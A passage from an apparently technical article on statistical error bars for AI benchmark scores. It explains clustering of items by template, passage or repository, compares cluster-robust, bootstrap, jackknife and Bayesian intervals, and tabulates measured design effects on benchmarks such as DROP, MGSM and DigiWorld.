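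An earlier version of the paper, by Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), demonstrates this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment has an effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The simulation drew a random 1% sample 10,000 times. The standard error without clustering averaged 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. The cluster-robust standard error averaged 0.051, and its intervals contained the true value every time. The larger standard error would have been correct if the 100 clusters had been randomly selected from 1,000. The sample would look the same in both cases, so the researcher needs outside knowledge of how it was drawn.

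Let q be the share of all relevant clusters that the sample includes. For the average score on G equal-sized clusters, each with a small random sample of its possible items,

Var(s̄) = (1 − q)τ²/G + [ p(1 − p) − τ² ]/n

where τ² is the variance of the solve rates between clusters. The usual cluster-robust formula assumes that q is close to zero, as does a GLMM that averages over new clusters. At q = 1 the first term disappears because no clusters are missing. For values in between, the variance is a weighted average of these two extremes, and Abadie and colleagues derive the same weighting for treatment effects.

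Take the earlier example of 100 templates with ten variants each, an accuracy of 70% and an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The same scores have several possible standard errors:

| What the claim covers and how the items were chosen | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| A very large population of templates, with 100 drawn at random | 2.79 |
| A population of 200 templates, with 100 drawn at random | 2.15 |
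| A large pool of items, drawn one at a time regardless of template | 1.45 |
| These 100 templates only, with new variants of each | 1.21 |
| These 1,000 items only | At most 1.21; zero if the AI model's answers never vary |

The last row is benchmark accuracy. Anyone who treats a benchmark as a fixed list of items should therefore not adjust for clustering by shared source, however strongly the scores within a template are correlated.

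Few benchmark developers draw their templates or repositories at random from a defined population, so q usually depends on the claim and cannot be looked up. Someone who uses 12 repositories to make a claim about Python programming in general is treating them as a tiny share of a large population. Someone who maintains those 12 repositories and wants to know how well an AI model handles new tasks in them can set q to 1, but the resulting narrower error bar is valid only for claims about those repositories.

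Abadie and colleagues identify a second reason to cluster, which applies even to a fixed list. If an evaluator compares two prompt wordings by randomly assigning each repository to one of them, the harder repositories may happen to get the first wording. Their tasks would together lower its score, so the error bar on the comparison must allow for clustering by repository. The evaluator can see this kind of clustering in the data, unlike the share of clusters that the sample includes, and can avoid it by testing every task under both wordings.

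## Simulations with a known true score

In a simulation, the analyst chooses an AI model's true generalised accuracy, generates thousands of artificial benchmarks from it, and counts how many of the resulting intervals contain it. Real benchmark data do not allow this check, because the true accuracy is unknown. The simulation's result applies only to the form of dependence that the analyst built in.

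### Beta-binomial clusters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several interval methods on small benchmarks. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual normal interval when there are many independent items. Their experiment on clustered questions generated each artificial benchmark as follows, in the notation used here:

p ~ Uniform(0, 1)

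d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

π_c ~ Beta( dp, d(1 − p) )

s_ic = 1 with probability π_c, and 0 otherwise

The true accuracy p is the mean over clusters of π_c, the solve rate in cluster c. Given p and d, the number of items solved in a cluster has a beta-binomial distribution. The variance of π_c is p(1 − p)/(1 + d), so the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d). The clustering is strong, because with this distribution for d, ρ averages about 0.6 and exceeds 0.5 in 63% of the benchmarks.

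Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values of p and, for each value, generated 200 benchmarks each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They calculated normal, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, both ignoring the clusters and allowing for them. They also included the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, two standard methods for independent 0/1 data.

Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every sample size. In small samples, coverage was too low for both the bootstrap interval and the normal interval with Miller's cluster-robust standard error.

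Part of the shortfall occurs even without clustering. In a separate experiment with 100 independent items, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clustering makes the normal approximation worse by reducing the effective sample size. If 100 items form ten clusters of ten and ρ is 0.6, they carry about as much information as 16 independent items.

The cluster-robust standard error also falls to zero when the AI model solves every item. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on a benchmark with five clusters, and it solves either all or none of the items in each cluster. It gets a perfect score 59% of the time, and its interval then has zero width at 100%.

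The clustered Bayesian interval avoids this problem because it accounts for every accuracy that could plausibly have produced the scores. The calculation draws 10,000 pairs of p and d from their prior distributions and weights each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed cluster totals. It then resamples the values of p according to those weights and takes the middle 95% of them as the interval. The slowest interval calculation in the study took about 0.2 seconds.

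### The advantage of knowing the generating model

The clustered Bayesian method used exactly the model and priors that generated the data. Under those conditions, the definition of posterior probability guarantees that a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time, averaged over the prior, at any sample size. The good coverage in the main experiment therefore confirms that the calculation works, but is weak evidence that the method would work on a real benchmark.

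Bowyer and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the prior for accuracy. They generated accuracies from three other distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, while the Bayesian method continued to assume that all accuracies were equally likely. Its coverage stayed close to the target, and the coverage of the other methods still tended to fall below it in small samples. The results were much the same when they fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and generated 3,000 benchmarks for each value.

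These tests answer the objection about the prior for p, but the simulated clusters were still beta-binomial. The tests do not cover benchmarks where most templates are easy for the AI model and a few are impossible, or where large repositories are harder than small ones.

The prior for d may matter more in practice. It gives an intraclass correlation below 0.1 a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so 10,000 draws would contain about one such value. On a weakly clustered benchmark with many clusters, the calculation would depend on very few useful draws. An evaluator who expects weak clustering should choose a prior that allows for it and check that many draws receive substantial weight.

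The general approach does not require a beta-binomial model. Bowyer and colleagues instead used a bivariate probit in their experiment on pairs of AI models.

### Three strengths of clustering

Mandujano Reyes simulated the standard error of a single AI model's score separately from multiple comparisons between models. The simulation used 30 artificial benchmarks at each of three strengths of clustering, and each benchmark had 250 clusters. At the three strengths, the cluster-robust standard error was on average about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one. By the coverage formula used earlier, naive 95% intervals would contain the true accuracy about 84%, 78% and 65% of the time.

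According to the paper's appendix, clusters accounted for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 of the latent variance on the logit scale. These shares are not values of ρ. If they were, the design effect would give standard-error ratios of about 2.1, 2.6 and 3.3.

The reported ratios fit a different reading, in which the stated variance covers differences in difficulty between clusters and items but not the chance variation in individual answers. In the first setting, the latent standard deviation is 1.5, so the variance is 2.25 and the clusters' share is 0.675. Chance adds π²/3, or 3.29, to the latent variance. The latent correlation is therefore 0.675/5.54, or 0.12, which at 50% accuracy corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.08. The same calculation for all three settings, with cluster sizes spread evenly over the stated ranges, gives:

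| Clusters' share of latent variance | Latent standard deviation | Items per cluster | Implied ρ | Ratio from the design effect | Simulated ratio (range over 30 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 8–16 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 1.4 (1.24–1.50) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8–16 | 0.13 | 1.6 | 1.6 (1.46–1.73) |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8–24 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.1 (1.91–2.40) |

The simulation therefore agrees with the theory, and its correlations are much weaker than the stated shares suggest. The ranges show how much the estimated ratio varies between benchmarks, even with 250 clusters.

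### Mixed models that find no clustering

In a first version of this simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted a linear mixed model to weakly clustered 0/1 scores. The fit was singular, with both variances estimated at zero, although the simulated scores were clustered. Mandujano Reyes therefore calculated the standard errors directly from Miller's formula.

A mixed model detects clustering when cluster averages vary more than they would if the items were independent. When clustering is weak, the averages can vary less than that by chance, and the estimated cluster variance is then zero. For 12 clusters of ten items with ρ = 0.05, the probability of a zero estimate is about 22% under a normal approximation, even though the correct error bar is 20% wider than the naive one. With 100 such clusters, the probability is below 1%.

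Miller's formula does not solve this problem for an individual benchmark. When clusters are equal in size, it uses the same variation between cluster averages, so in the same unlucky samples its standard error is roughly equal to the naive one or smaller. An estimated cluster variance of zero is therefore weak evidence of independence when there are few clusters.

### Why intervals are too narrow with few clusters

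Two errors make cluster-robust intervals too narrow, and both shrink as the number of clusters grows. First, the formula uses each cluster's deviation from the observed average, and these deviations are smaller than those from the true accuracy because the average is computed from the same clusters. For G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance. Second, an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed average does not account for the uncertainty in the estimated standard error.

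The correction G/(G − 1) removes the first error when clusters have equal sizes. Replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom removes the second if cluster averages are also normal. Under these favourable conditions, the coverage of a 95% interval is:

| Clusters | Uncorrected variance, 1.96 | Corrected variance, 1.96 | Corrected variance, t value | t value |
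|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 95% | 2.78 |
| 12 | 91% | 92% | 95% | 2.20 |
| 30 | 94% | 94% | 95% | 2.05 |

The ordinary cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and recalculates the score each time. It also measures variation around the observed average, so its variance is too small by the same factor of (G − 1)/G. More resamples do not correct this, because they all come from the same few clusters.

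Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, demonstrated these problems in simulated regressions with 5 to 30 clusters. They tested a true hypothesis at the 5% level, so a correct method would reject it 5% of the time. Each rejection means that a 95% interval misses the true value. In the main experiment, with 30 observations per cluster, standard errors that ignored clustering led to rejection in 43% to 50% of the datasets. With cluster-robust standard errors, the rate was typically around 10%, which is much better but still too high. Using the cluster bootstrap to estimate the standard error gave very similar results, except with five clusters.

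### CR2, the jackknife and the wild bootstrap

Unequal clusters make the first error worse. A large cluster pulls the benchmark average towards its own, so its deviation from that average is much too small. CR2 and CR3 are corrected variance formulas that enlarge the deviations of large clusters. For a plain average, the general formulas in the guide by MacKinnon and colleagues reduce to

CR2 = (1/n²) Σ_c D_c² / (1 − m_c/n)

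CR3 = ((G − 1)/G) × (1/n²) Σ_c D_c² / (1 − m_c/n)²

where D_c is the sum of the deviations s_ic − s̄ in cluster c, and m_c is the number of items in it. CR3 is a jackknife, which estimates the variance by leaving out one cluster at a time and recalculating the score.

If all clusters have the same size, as on a benchmark with ten variants of every template, both formulas equal the ordinary cluster-robust variance multiplied by G/(G − 1), so CR2 adds nothing. CR2 helps when cluster sizes are uneven, for example when tasks are clustered by repository and some repositories have many more tasks than others.

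CR2 is exactly unbiased if the items are independent and have equal variance, but evaluators use it because they suspect the items are dependent. Suppose a benchmark has 12 clusters, one of which contains half the items, and nearly all the variation in the score comes from differences between clusters. The square root of the average variance estimate is then 38% below the true standard error with the usual G/(G − 1) correction, 22% below it with CR2, and 1% above it with CR3.

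The simulations in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) also favour the jackknife when cluster sizes vary widely. One has 50 clusters with sizes proportional to the number of companies incorporated in different US states. When a single cluster dominates, confidence intervals can have poor coverage even if the variance estimate is accurate on average, because each estimate depends mostly on that cluster's deviation. The theory in MacKinnon and colleagues' guide requires the largest cluster's share of the sample to shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

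The jackknife is also less reliable when a comparison depends on a few clusters, for example when an evaluator tries a new prompt on only two of 12 repositories. In simulations of policy evaluations, *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) reports much better results from the jackknife than from the usual standard errors. However, jackknife tests could still reject true hypotheses far too often when few clusters received the treatment.

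The wild cluster bootstrap addresses the second error by replacing 1.96 with critical values estimated from the data. To test whether an AI model's accuracy could be p_0, the evaluator would:

1. Subtract p_0 from every score.
2. For each cluster, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its deviations.
3. Divide the new average deviation by its cluster-robust standard error.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and reject p_0 if the original ratio is more extreme than about 95% of the simulated ones.

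The 95% interval contains every value of p_0 that the test does not reject. Reversing a whole cluster preserves the dependence within it. The method also allows clusters of different sizes. In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, it rejected true hypotheses close to 5% of the time, including in an example with six clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using it routinely, at least as a check on other methods.

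The wild bootstrap cannot make up for having very few clusters. With five clusters, there are only 32 possible sign patterns. For a plain average, the original pattern and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 6%, and a strict two-sided test at the 5% level can never reject any hypothesised accuracy. With six clusters, the minimum p-value is about 3%.

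Another limitation is that random sign changes produce a symmetric distribution, while cluster scores are skewed when accuracy is near 100%, with most slightly above the average and a few far below it. Cameron and colleagues note that when the estimate has a skewed distribution, the method remains valid in large samples but loses some of its advantage over the normal approximation. Their main simulations used normally distributed data, so they do not directly test the method on benchmarks where an AI model answers almost every item correctly.

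### Bootstraps for nested texts

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated 0/1 scores for a language model that labels texts, with several texts from each person. In the terms used here, people are clusters, texts are items, and a correct label scores 1. The average accuracy was 90%, and accuracy varied from person to person following a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives ρ ≈ 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, with 1,000 samples for each number of people.

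With about 30 texts per person, an interval that ignored the clusters contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The design effect, 1 + 29 × 0.11 = 4.2, predicts coverage of about 66%.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian interval designed for clustered 0/1 data, but survey statisticians had proposed one in 1998. Anglin tested a version of it that replaces the number of items with

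n_eff × (1.96/t)²

where n_eff is the effective sample size and t is the same t value as above. The analyst then puts this number into the Wilson formula, or into the similar Agresti–Coull formula, which adds two successes and two failures to the data. Both adjusted intervals had coverage close to 95%. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval had a coverage of 94.7% with both adjustments and 93.0% without the t adjustment.

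Suppose an AI model solves 90% of 480 items in 12 equal clusters, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 4.9, so the effective sample size is 98, and the t adjustment reduces it to 78. The adjusted Wilson interval runs from 81.3% to 94.9%. The naive interval runs from 87.3% to 92.7%, less than half as wide.

Anglin also compared the cluster bootstrap with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people and then draws texts with replacement within each selected person. To prevent intervals of zero width, Anglin tested versions of both that add an artificial person with one correct and one incorrect label before resampling.

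With about three texts per person, this version of the cluster bootstrap had coverage close to 95%, while the hierarchical bootstrap's coverage was somewhat too high. With 20 people and 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical one. Without the artificial person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was below 90% when there were fewer than 20 people. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for very small clusters. For larger clusters, Anglin recommends the adjusted Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval for simple proportions and the hierarchical bootstrap for other measures.

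The hierarchical bootstrap's success may not carry over to other benchmarks. The differences between cluster averages already include the chance variation within clusters, and resampling the items adds most of that variation a second time. For G equal clusters of m items, and without the artificial cluster, the average bootstrap variance divided by the true variance is

(G − 1)/G + (1 − ρ)(m − 1) / ( m(1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

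With 20 people, 30 texts each and ρ = 0.11, this makes the standard error about 7% too large. The correct t value for 20 clusters is also about 7% larger than 1.96, so using 1.96 nearly cancels the error. With three texts per person, the standard error is about 20% too large, which explains the excess caution.

The errors no longer cancel when there are fewer clusters and a stronger correlation. For 12 clusters of 40 items with ρ = 0.3, the interval needs to be 12% wider than one based on 1.96 correct standard errors, but the hierarchical bootstrap's standard error is slightly too small. Anglin's simulations of nested texts used only one accuracy and one correlation, so they could not reveal this failure.

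## How large the understatement is on released benchmarks

An evaluator can calculate the naive and cluster-robust standard errors from the same scores on a released benchmark and divide the second by the first. The ratio measures the understatement if the claim is about a wider population of clusters and the benchmark has enough clusters to estimate the variation between them.

### Reading passages and translated problems

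The first widely used figures are Miller's, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, the cluster-robust standard error was 1.34 points and the naive one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. On MGSM, the two errors were 1.62 and 0.86 points, a ratio of 1.88. On RACE-H, which takes its reading questions from school examinations, they were 0.51 and 0.46 points, a ratio of 1.10.

Miller does not report ρ, but the ratios imply approximate values. The square of the ratio is the design effect, so for clusters of equal size

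ρ = (ratio² − 1)/(m − 1)

DROP has 16.4 questions per passage on average (9,622 questions on 588 passages), MGSM has 10 versions of each problem, and RACE-H has 3.35 questions per passage (3,498 questions on 1,045 passages). Therefore

DROP: (3.05² − 1)/15.4 = 8.30/15.4 = 0.54

MGSM: (1.88² − 1)/9 = 2.53/9 = 0.28

RACE-H: (1.10² − 1)/2.35 = 0.21/2.35 = 0.09

The figures for the two reading tests are probably somewhat high, because passages differ in their number of questions and those with many questions contribute most of the pairs. For example, if the standard deviation of questions per passage on DROP were half the average, ρ would be 0.43 instead of 0.54.

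DROP scores are also not strictly binary, because the benchmark's F1 score gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the correct one. The ratio of 3.05 is still valid, since the cluster-robust formula works for any kind of score, but the 0.54 is a correlation between partial-credit scores and has no simple conversion to a latent correlation. Miller found two errors with opposite effects in the technical report on Llama 3, a family of AI models from Meta. The report used the formula for 0/1 scores even on F1 scores, which makes intervals too wide, and ignored shared passages, which makes them too narrow. Miller expects the published intervals for reading comprehension to be too narrow on balance.

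The effective sample sizes are about 1,030 for DROP, 710 for MGSM and 2,890 for RACE-H. RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP but provides nearly three times as much information about generalised accuracy. By the coverage formula, naive 95% intervals would contain the true value 48% of the time on DROP, 70% on MGSM and 93% on RACE-H.

### Questions generated from rules and templates

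*DiagnosticIQ* has 6,690 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 rules that engineers wrote for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Each rule specifies the sensor readings that trigger an alarm and the repairs or inspections a technician should consider. A program splits the rule into the combinations of readings that can trigger it, then pairs each combination with correct and incorrect actions, so a single rule yields dozens of similar questions. The clustering analysis uses only the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule, and leaves out the 1,510 that ask which action does not belong.

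The paper reports an average intraclass correlation of 0.896 across 30 AI models. With about 45 questions per rule, the design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.896, or about 40. The effective sample size is then about 130, slightly more than one question per rule, and the error bar should be about six times as wide as one that treats the questions as independent.

Other results in the same paper point to a much lower correlation. At 75% accuracy, ρ = 0.9 would require the rules' solve rates to have a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. The observed standard deviation averages 22 points, which implies that ρ is about 0.24 after subtracting chance variation. An AI model also got all or none of a rule's questions right in only 7.3% of cases. If solve rates followed a beta distribution, ρ = 0.9 would make this happen in more than 80% of cases.

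The paper also calculates intervals that treat each rule as one observation. These extend 4.14 points either side of the score on average, compared with 1.28 points for intervals that treat questions as independent. The ratio is 3.2, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10.5, a ρ of 0.21 and an effective sample size of about 500. The paper calls the sixfold figure a looser bound, and 3.2 is the better estimate. The 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average score over 45 questions, which is 45ρ/(1 + 44ρ), or about 0.92 when ρ is 0.21.

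Even the smaller correction makes the leading models hard to separate. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within one point of each other when every type of equipment had equal weight. A bootstrap that resampled questions placed the rating of Claude Opus 4.6 clearly above that of GPT-5.4, but when the paper used rules as the unit of analysis, no two of the four closest leading models differed significantly. The difference between the top two had a p-value of 0.51 by rule and 0.15 by question, so it was not significant under either method.

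Mathematics problems generated from templates give a similar ratio. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses 100 templates with 20 instances each, or 2,000 problems. Even with that many, one AI model's accuracy in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving it would take about 400 templates. The paper estimates that about 213 original problems, one per template, would give the same precision as the 2,000 generated ones. The design effect is therefore 2,000/213, or 9.4, which implies a ρ of 0.44 and a standard-error ratio of 3.1.

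Qiu reports a higher ρ, about 0.74, for templates in the English GSM-Symbolic. The difference is probably partly because Qiu averages 16 attempts at each problem. Averaging removes most of the chance variation, so the variants of a template look more alike than they would if each had a single 0/1 score.

### Repeated verdicts on one item

Repeated answers to the same question form even tighter clusters. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight AI models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether a response to a reasoning problem agreed with the reference answer. They used three prompts and 250 items from VerifyBench and a harder version of it, and collected ten verdicts per item under each prompt. People had already labelled every response as correct or incorrect.

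For each AI model and prompt, they compared how much the share of positive verdicts varied from item to item with how much it would be expected to vary if the ten verdicts were independent. They did this separately for correct and incorrect responses, so that the difference between the two groups would not count as correlation. On VerifyBench, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across both versions of the benchmark, the naive standard error was too small by a median factor of about 2.7. The correlation had no apparent relation to the size of the AI model.

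Asking an AI model again adds very little information. With the main prompt, the least correlated model had a ρ of 0.503, so ten of its verdicts were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.503) = 1.81 independent verdicts. Twenty would be equivalent to 1.89, and no number could be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 1.99.

These results do not conflict with Ali's, which concern a fixed set of questions. Here the correlation comes from differences between items, because an AI model misjudges some items nearly every time and others hardly ever. One of the prompts asked the AI models to rate difficulty, and their ratings accounted for at most 35% of this excess variation.

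Zhang and Martinez also show that ignoring the correlation can bias an estimate as well as its error bar. An analyst without human labels can try to infer an AI model's error rates from the pattern of its repeated verdicts. The usual method assumes that errors on the same item are independent, so it treats consistent verdicts as accurate ones. If an AI model accepts a wrong response ten times out of ten, the method gives that response a probability close to 1 of being correct. Zhang and Martinez calculated 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate in 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and benchmark version, and none contained the rate computed from the human labels.

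Their beta-binomial alternative adds one parameter for the correlation. Its intervals contained the rate from the human labels in 90% of the combinations on VerifyBench and 57% on the harder version. This improvement came with much wider intervals, which averaged 53 percentage points on VerifyBench, compared with 4 points for the method that assumes independence.

### Scenarios and apps in computer-use tests

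In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) measured variation at several levels of DigiWorld, a benchmark for AI agents that operate phone apps. DigiWorld has 387 scenarios in 15 apps. Each scenario is a task template, such as sending a given amount of money to a given person. The benchmark varies the task details, the data in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen.

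They do not report an intraclass correlation, but one can be calculated from their standard deviations. Within an app, scenario success rates had a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points before correcting for chance and 25 points after. The average success rate in their calibration data was 41%, so a single attempt has a variance of 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242. The correlation between two attempts at the same scenario is then 0.25²/0.242 = 0.26 using the corrected standard deviation and 0.39²/0.242 = 0.63 using the raw one. The true correlation may be closer to 0.63, because each scenario's rate is based on about 57 attempts, so chance should account for very little of the 39 points.

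Success rates varied by only about 5 points between configurations of the same scenario, which adds about 0.01 to the correlation. Changing the theme or the data therefore does little to make attempts at one scenario independent.

D'Oro and colleagues used the corrected values in a simulation with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app and 81 attempts per scenario. A bootstrap that resampled only the attempts gave 95% intervals that contained the true success rate 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when the bootstrap also resampled configurations and reached 95% when it resampled scenarios too.

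Success rates also ranged across apps from 16% to 62% for the AI model used in the calibration. If the 15 apps' rates were spread evenly over that range, results on two scenarios from the same app would correlate at about 0.07. With 26 scenarios per app and one attempt at each, the standard-error ratio would be about 1.7. D'Oro and colleagues leave this variation out of their intervals because they treat the 15 apps as a fixed list. Their intervals therefore suit claims about those apps but are too narrow for claims about phone apps in general.

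### Very small and very large clusters

Some evaluations have almost no clustering. On Chatbot Arena, people enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two AI models' answers, so the same prompt rarely appears twice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) clustered the votes by prompt and found a median ratio of 1.000. Clustering by voter could give a different result, because one person's preferences may affect many votes.

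*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) is a moderate case. It compares research proposals by four AI models, using 200 sets of background literature. The four proposals for each set form six pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the 1,200 pairwise results into a rating for each AI model. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs made the intervals for the ratings 11% to 27% wider but did not change the most common ranking.

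Large clusters can matter even if their items are almost uncorrelated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analysed the difference in scores between AI models with adjacent ranks on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It grouped the benchmark's 12,032 questions into 14 subjects, with about 859 questions each. The median ρ was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, a standard-error ratio of 1.37. Two pairs of models had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5, and even the larger requires a ρ of only about 0.036.

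Estimates from 14 clusters are imprecise, and this correction is appropriate only if the 14 subjects represent a larger population. Qiu warns that the design-effect formula can fit well when items are grouped by subject and difficulty, even if the items have no common source.

### Related prompts without known clusters

Before Miller's measurements, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether results on different prompts were related. It used four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 AI models on each. Three of them, ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, have right-or-wrong answers. The fourth, CNN/Daily Mail, tests summaries of news articles.

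Siska and colleagues represented each prompt by the list of AI models' results on it and measured the similarity between each pair of lists. They then shuffled each model's results among the prompts, which kept its accuracy the same, and measured the similarities again. The real and shuffled similarities differed significantly on all four benchmarks. Prompts with similar meanings tended to have similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, prompts with similar results tended to have similar human explanations of why a model had failed, such as being unable to do the arithmetic. Siska and colleagues therefore consider shared points of failure a more likely cause of similar results than similar meanings.

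This test cannot show that an error bar is too narrow. Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between prompts, so a benchmark of independent items would give a significant result if some were easy for every AI model and others were hard for all.

Siska and colleagues also randomly reweighted the prompts 100,000 times and found that an AI model's accuracy could change by up to 10%. This works like a bootstrap that treats prompts as independent. At 70% accuracy on ANLI's 1,200 test items, the naive standard error is 1.3 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores would be about 12 points apart even without clustering. The study is early evidence that prompts are not interchangeable, but it does not provide a ρ for one AI model's score.

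### The measurements on one scale

The table lists the measurements in order of their standard-error ratio. The ratios for SWE-bench Verified, GSM-Symbolic, VerifyBench and DigiWorld are calculated from ρ with the formula for clusters of equal size. For SWE-bench Verified, ρ is Qiu's median of 0.034 for tasks from the same repository.

| Benchmark | Source | Cluster | Items or attempts per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Standard-error ratio |
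|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* | Votes on one prompt | About 1 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| RACE-H | Miller | Passage | 3.35 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| Research proposals | *What Proves You Wrong* | Set of literature | 6 | – | 1.2–1.6 | 1.11–1.27 |
| MMLU-Pro, score differences | Kotawala | Subject | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qiu | Repository | 42 | 0.034 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
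| MGSM | Miller | Translated problem | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 1.88 |
| VerifyBench | Zhang and Martinez | Verdicts on one item | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.4 | 2.4–3.1 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 variants | Qiu | Template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| DROP | Miller | Passage | 16.4 | 0.54 | 9.3 | 3.05 |
| Multilingual GSM-Symbolic | *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* | Template | 20 | 0.44 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| DiagnosticIQ, from rule-level intervals | *DiagnosticIQ* | Rule | 45 | 0.21 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
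| DigiWorld | D'Oro and colleagues | Attempts at one scenario | 57 | 0.26–0.63 | 15–36 | 3.9–6.0 |
| DiagnosticIQ, from the reported ρ | *DiagnosticIQ* | Rule | 45 | 0.90 | 40 | 6.4 |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified is a minimum, because its repositories are very unequal in size. Only three of the 12 have 40 or more tasks. If one repository contained half the tasks and the rest were equal in size, the same ρ would give a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 1.5.

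The ratio depends on both the size of the clusters and how correlated their items are. The two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, differ in both. If DROP had as few questions per passage as RACE-H but kept its own ρ, its ratio would fall from 3.05 to about 1.5. If RACE-H had as many questions per passage as DROP, its ratio would rise from 1.10 to about 1.5. Questions on the same MMLU-Pro subject are far less correlated than questions on the same RACE-H passage, but MMLU-Pro has the higher ratio because its clusters are about 250 times larger.

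The type of cluster alone does not predict the correction. Repeated verdicts and template variants tend to be strongly correlated, and tasks from one repository tend to be weakly correlated, but ρ for reading passages ranges from 0.09 to 0.54. ρ also varied widely between AI models on the same VerifyBench items. Multiplying every naive error bar by MGSM's correction factor of 1.88 would make RACE-H's error bar 71% too wide and leave DROP's 38% too narrow.

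The average of the table would not describe a typical benchmark either, because most of these researchers chose benchmarks where they already suspected clustering. If the items have source labels, an evaluator can calculate the ratio from existing scores. Without labels, the evaluator must first infer the clusters, for example from text embeddings, which represent the meaning of each question as a list of numbers.

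## Resampling experiments on GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench

In a resampling experiment, the researcher draws many small benchmarks from a large pool of existing results and calculates the standard deviation of their scores. This measures directly how much a score varies, instead of inferring it from a formula. Qiu ran this kind of experiment on GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench Verified, keeping the number of problems fixed and changing only how many templates or repositories they came from.

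### One hundred problems from fewer templates

GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates, each made from a question in GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems. Each template has 50 variants with different names and numbers (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026). Two harder versions, P1 and P2, add 100 and 50 templates made from the same questions, for a total of 250. Qiu used 20 variants of each template and had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small AI model for mathematics, attempt every problem 64 times.

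Each simulated benchmark had 100 problems, of which 40 came from the main version, 30 from P1 and 30 from P2. The score on a problem was the AI model's success rate over 16 of its attempts. Qiu counted an interval as correct if it contained the model's score on the whole pool. With 1,000 draws for each design, the results were:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation (points) | Coverage of the naive interval | Coverage of a template bootstrap |
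|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The naive interval is about 13.5 points wide in all four designs, which corresponds to a standard error of 3.4 points. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 9.24 points, an interval this wide would contain the true score 53% of the time, close to the 51% that Qiu measured.

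Variants add so little because templates account for about three quarters of the variance in problem scores (ρ = 0.74). This share would be smaller for scores from single attempts, which vary more by chance.

### Drawing from a finite pool

The naive interval's coverage of 0.99 in the first row is too high because the draws use up much of the pool. An evaluator who draws k of N items without replacement faces less uncertainty about the pool's average than one who draws from an unlimited supply. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, gives the standard deviation of the sample average as the standard deviation of the pool's scores multiplied by

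c(k) = √( (N − k) / (k(N − 1)) )

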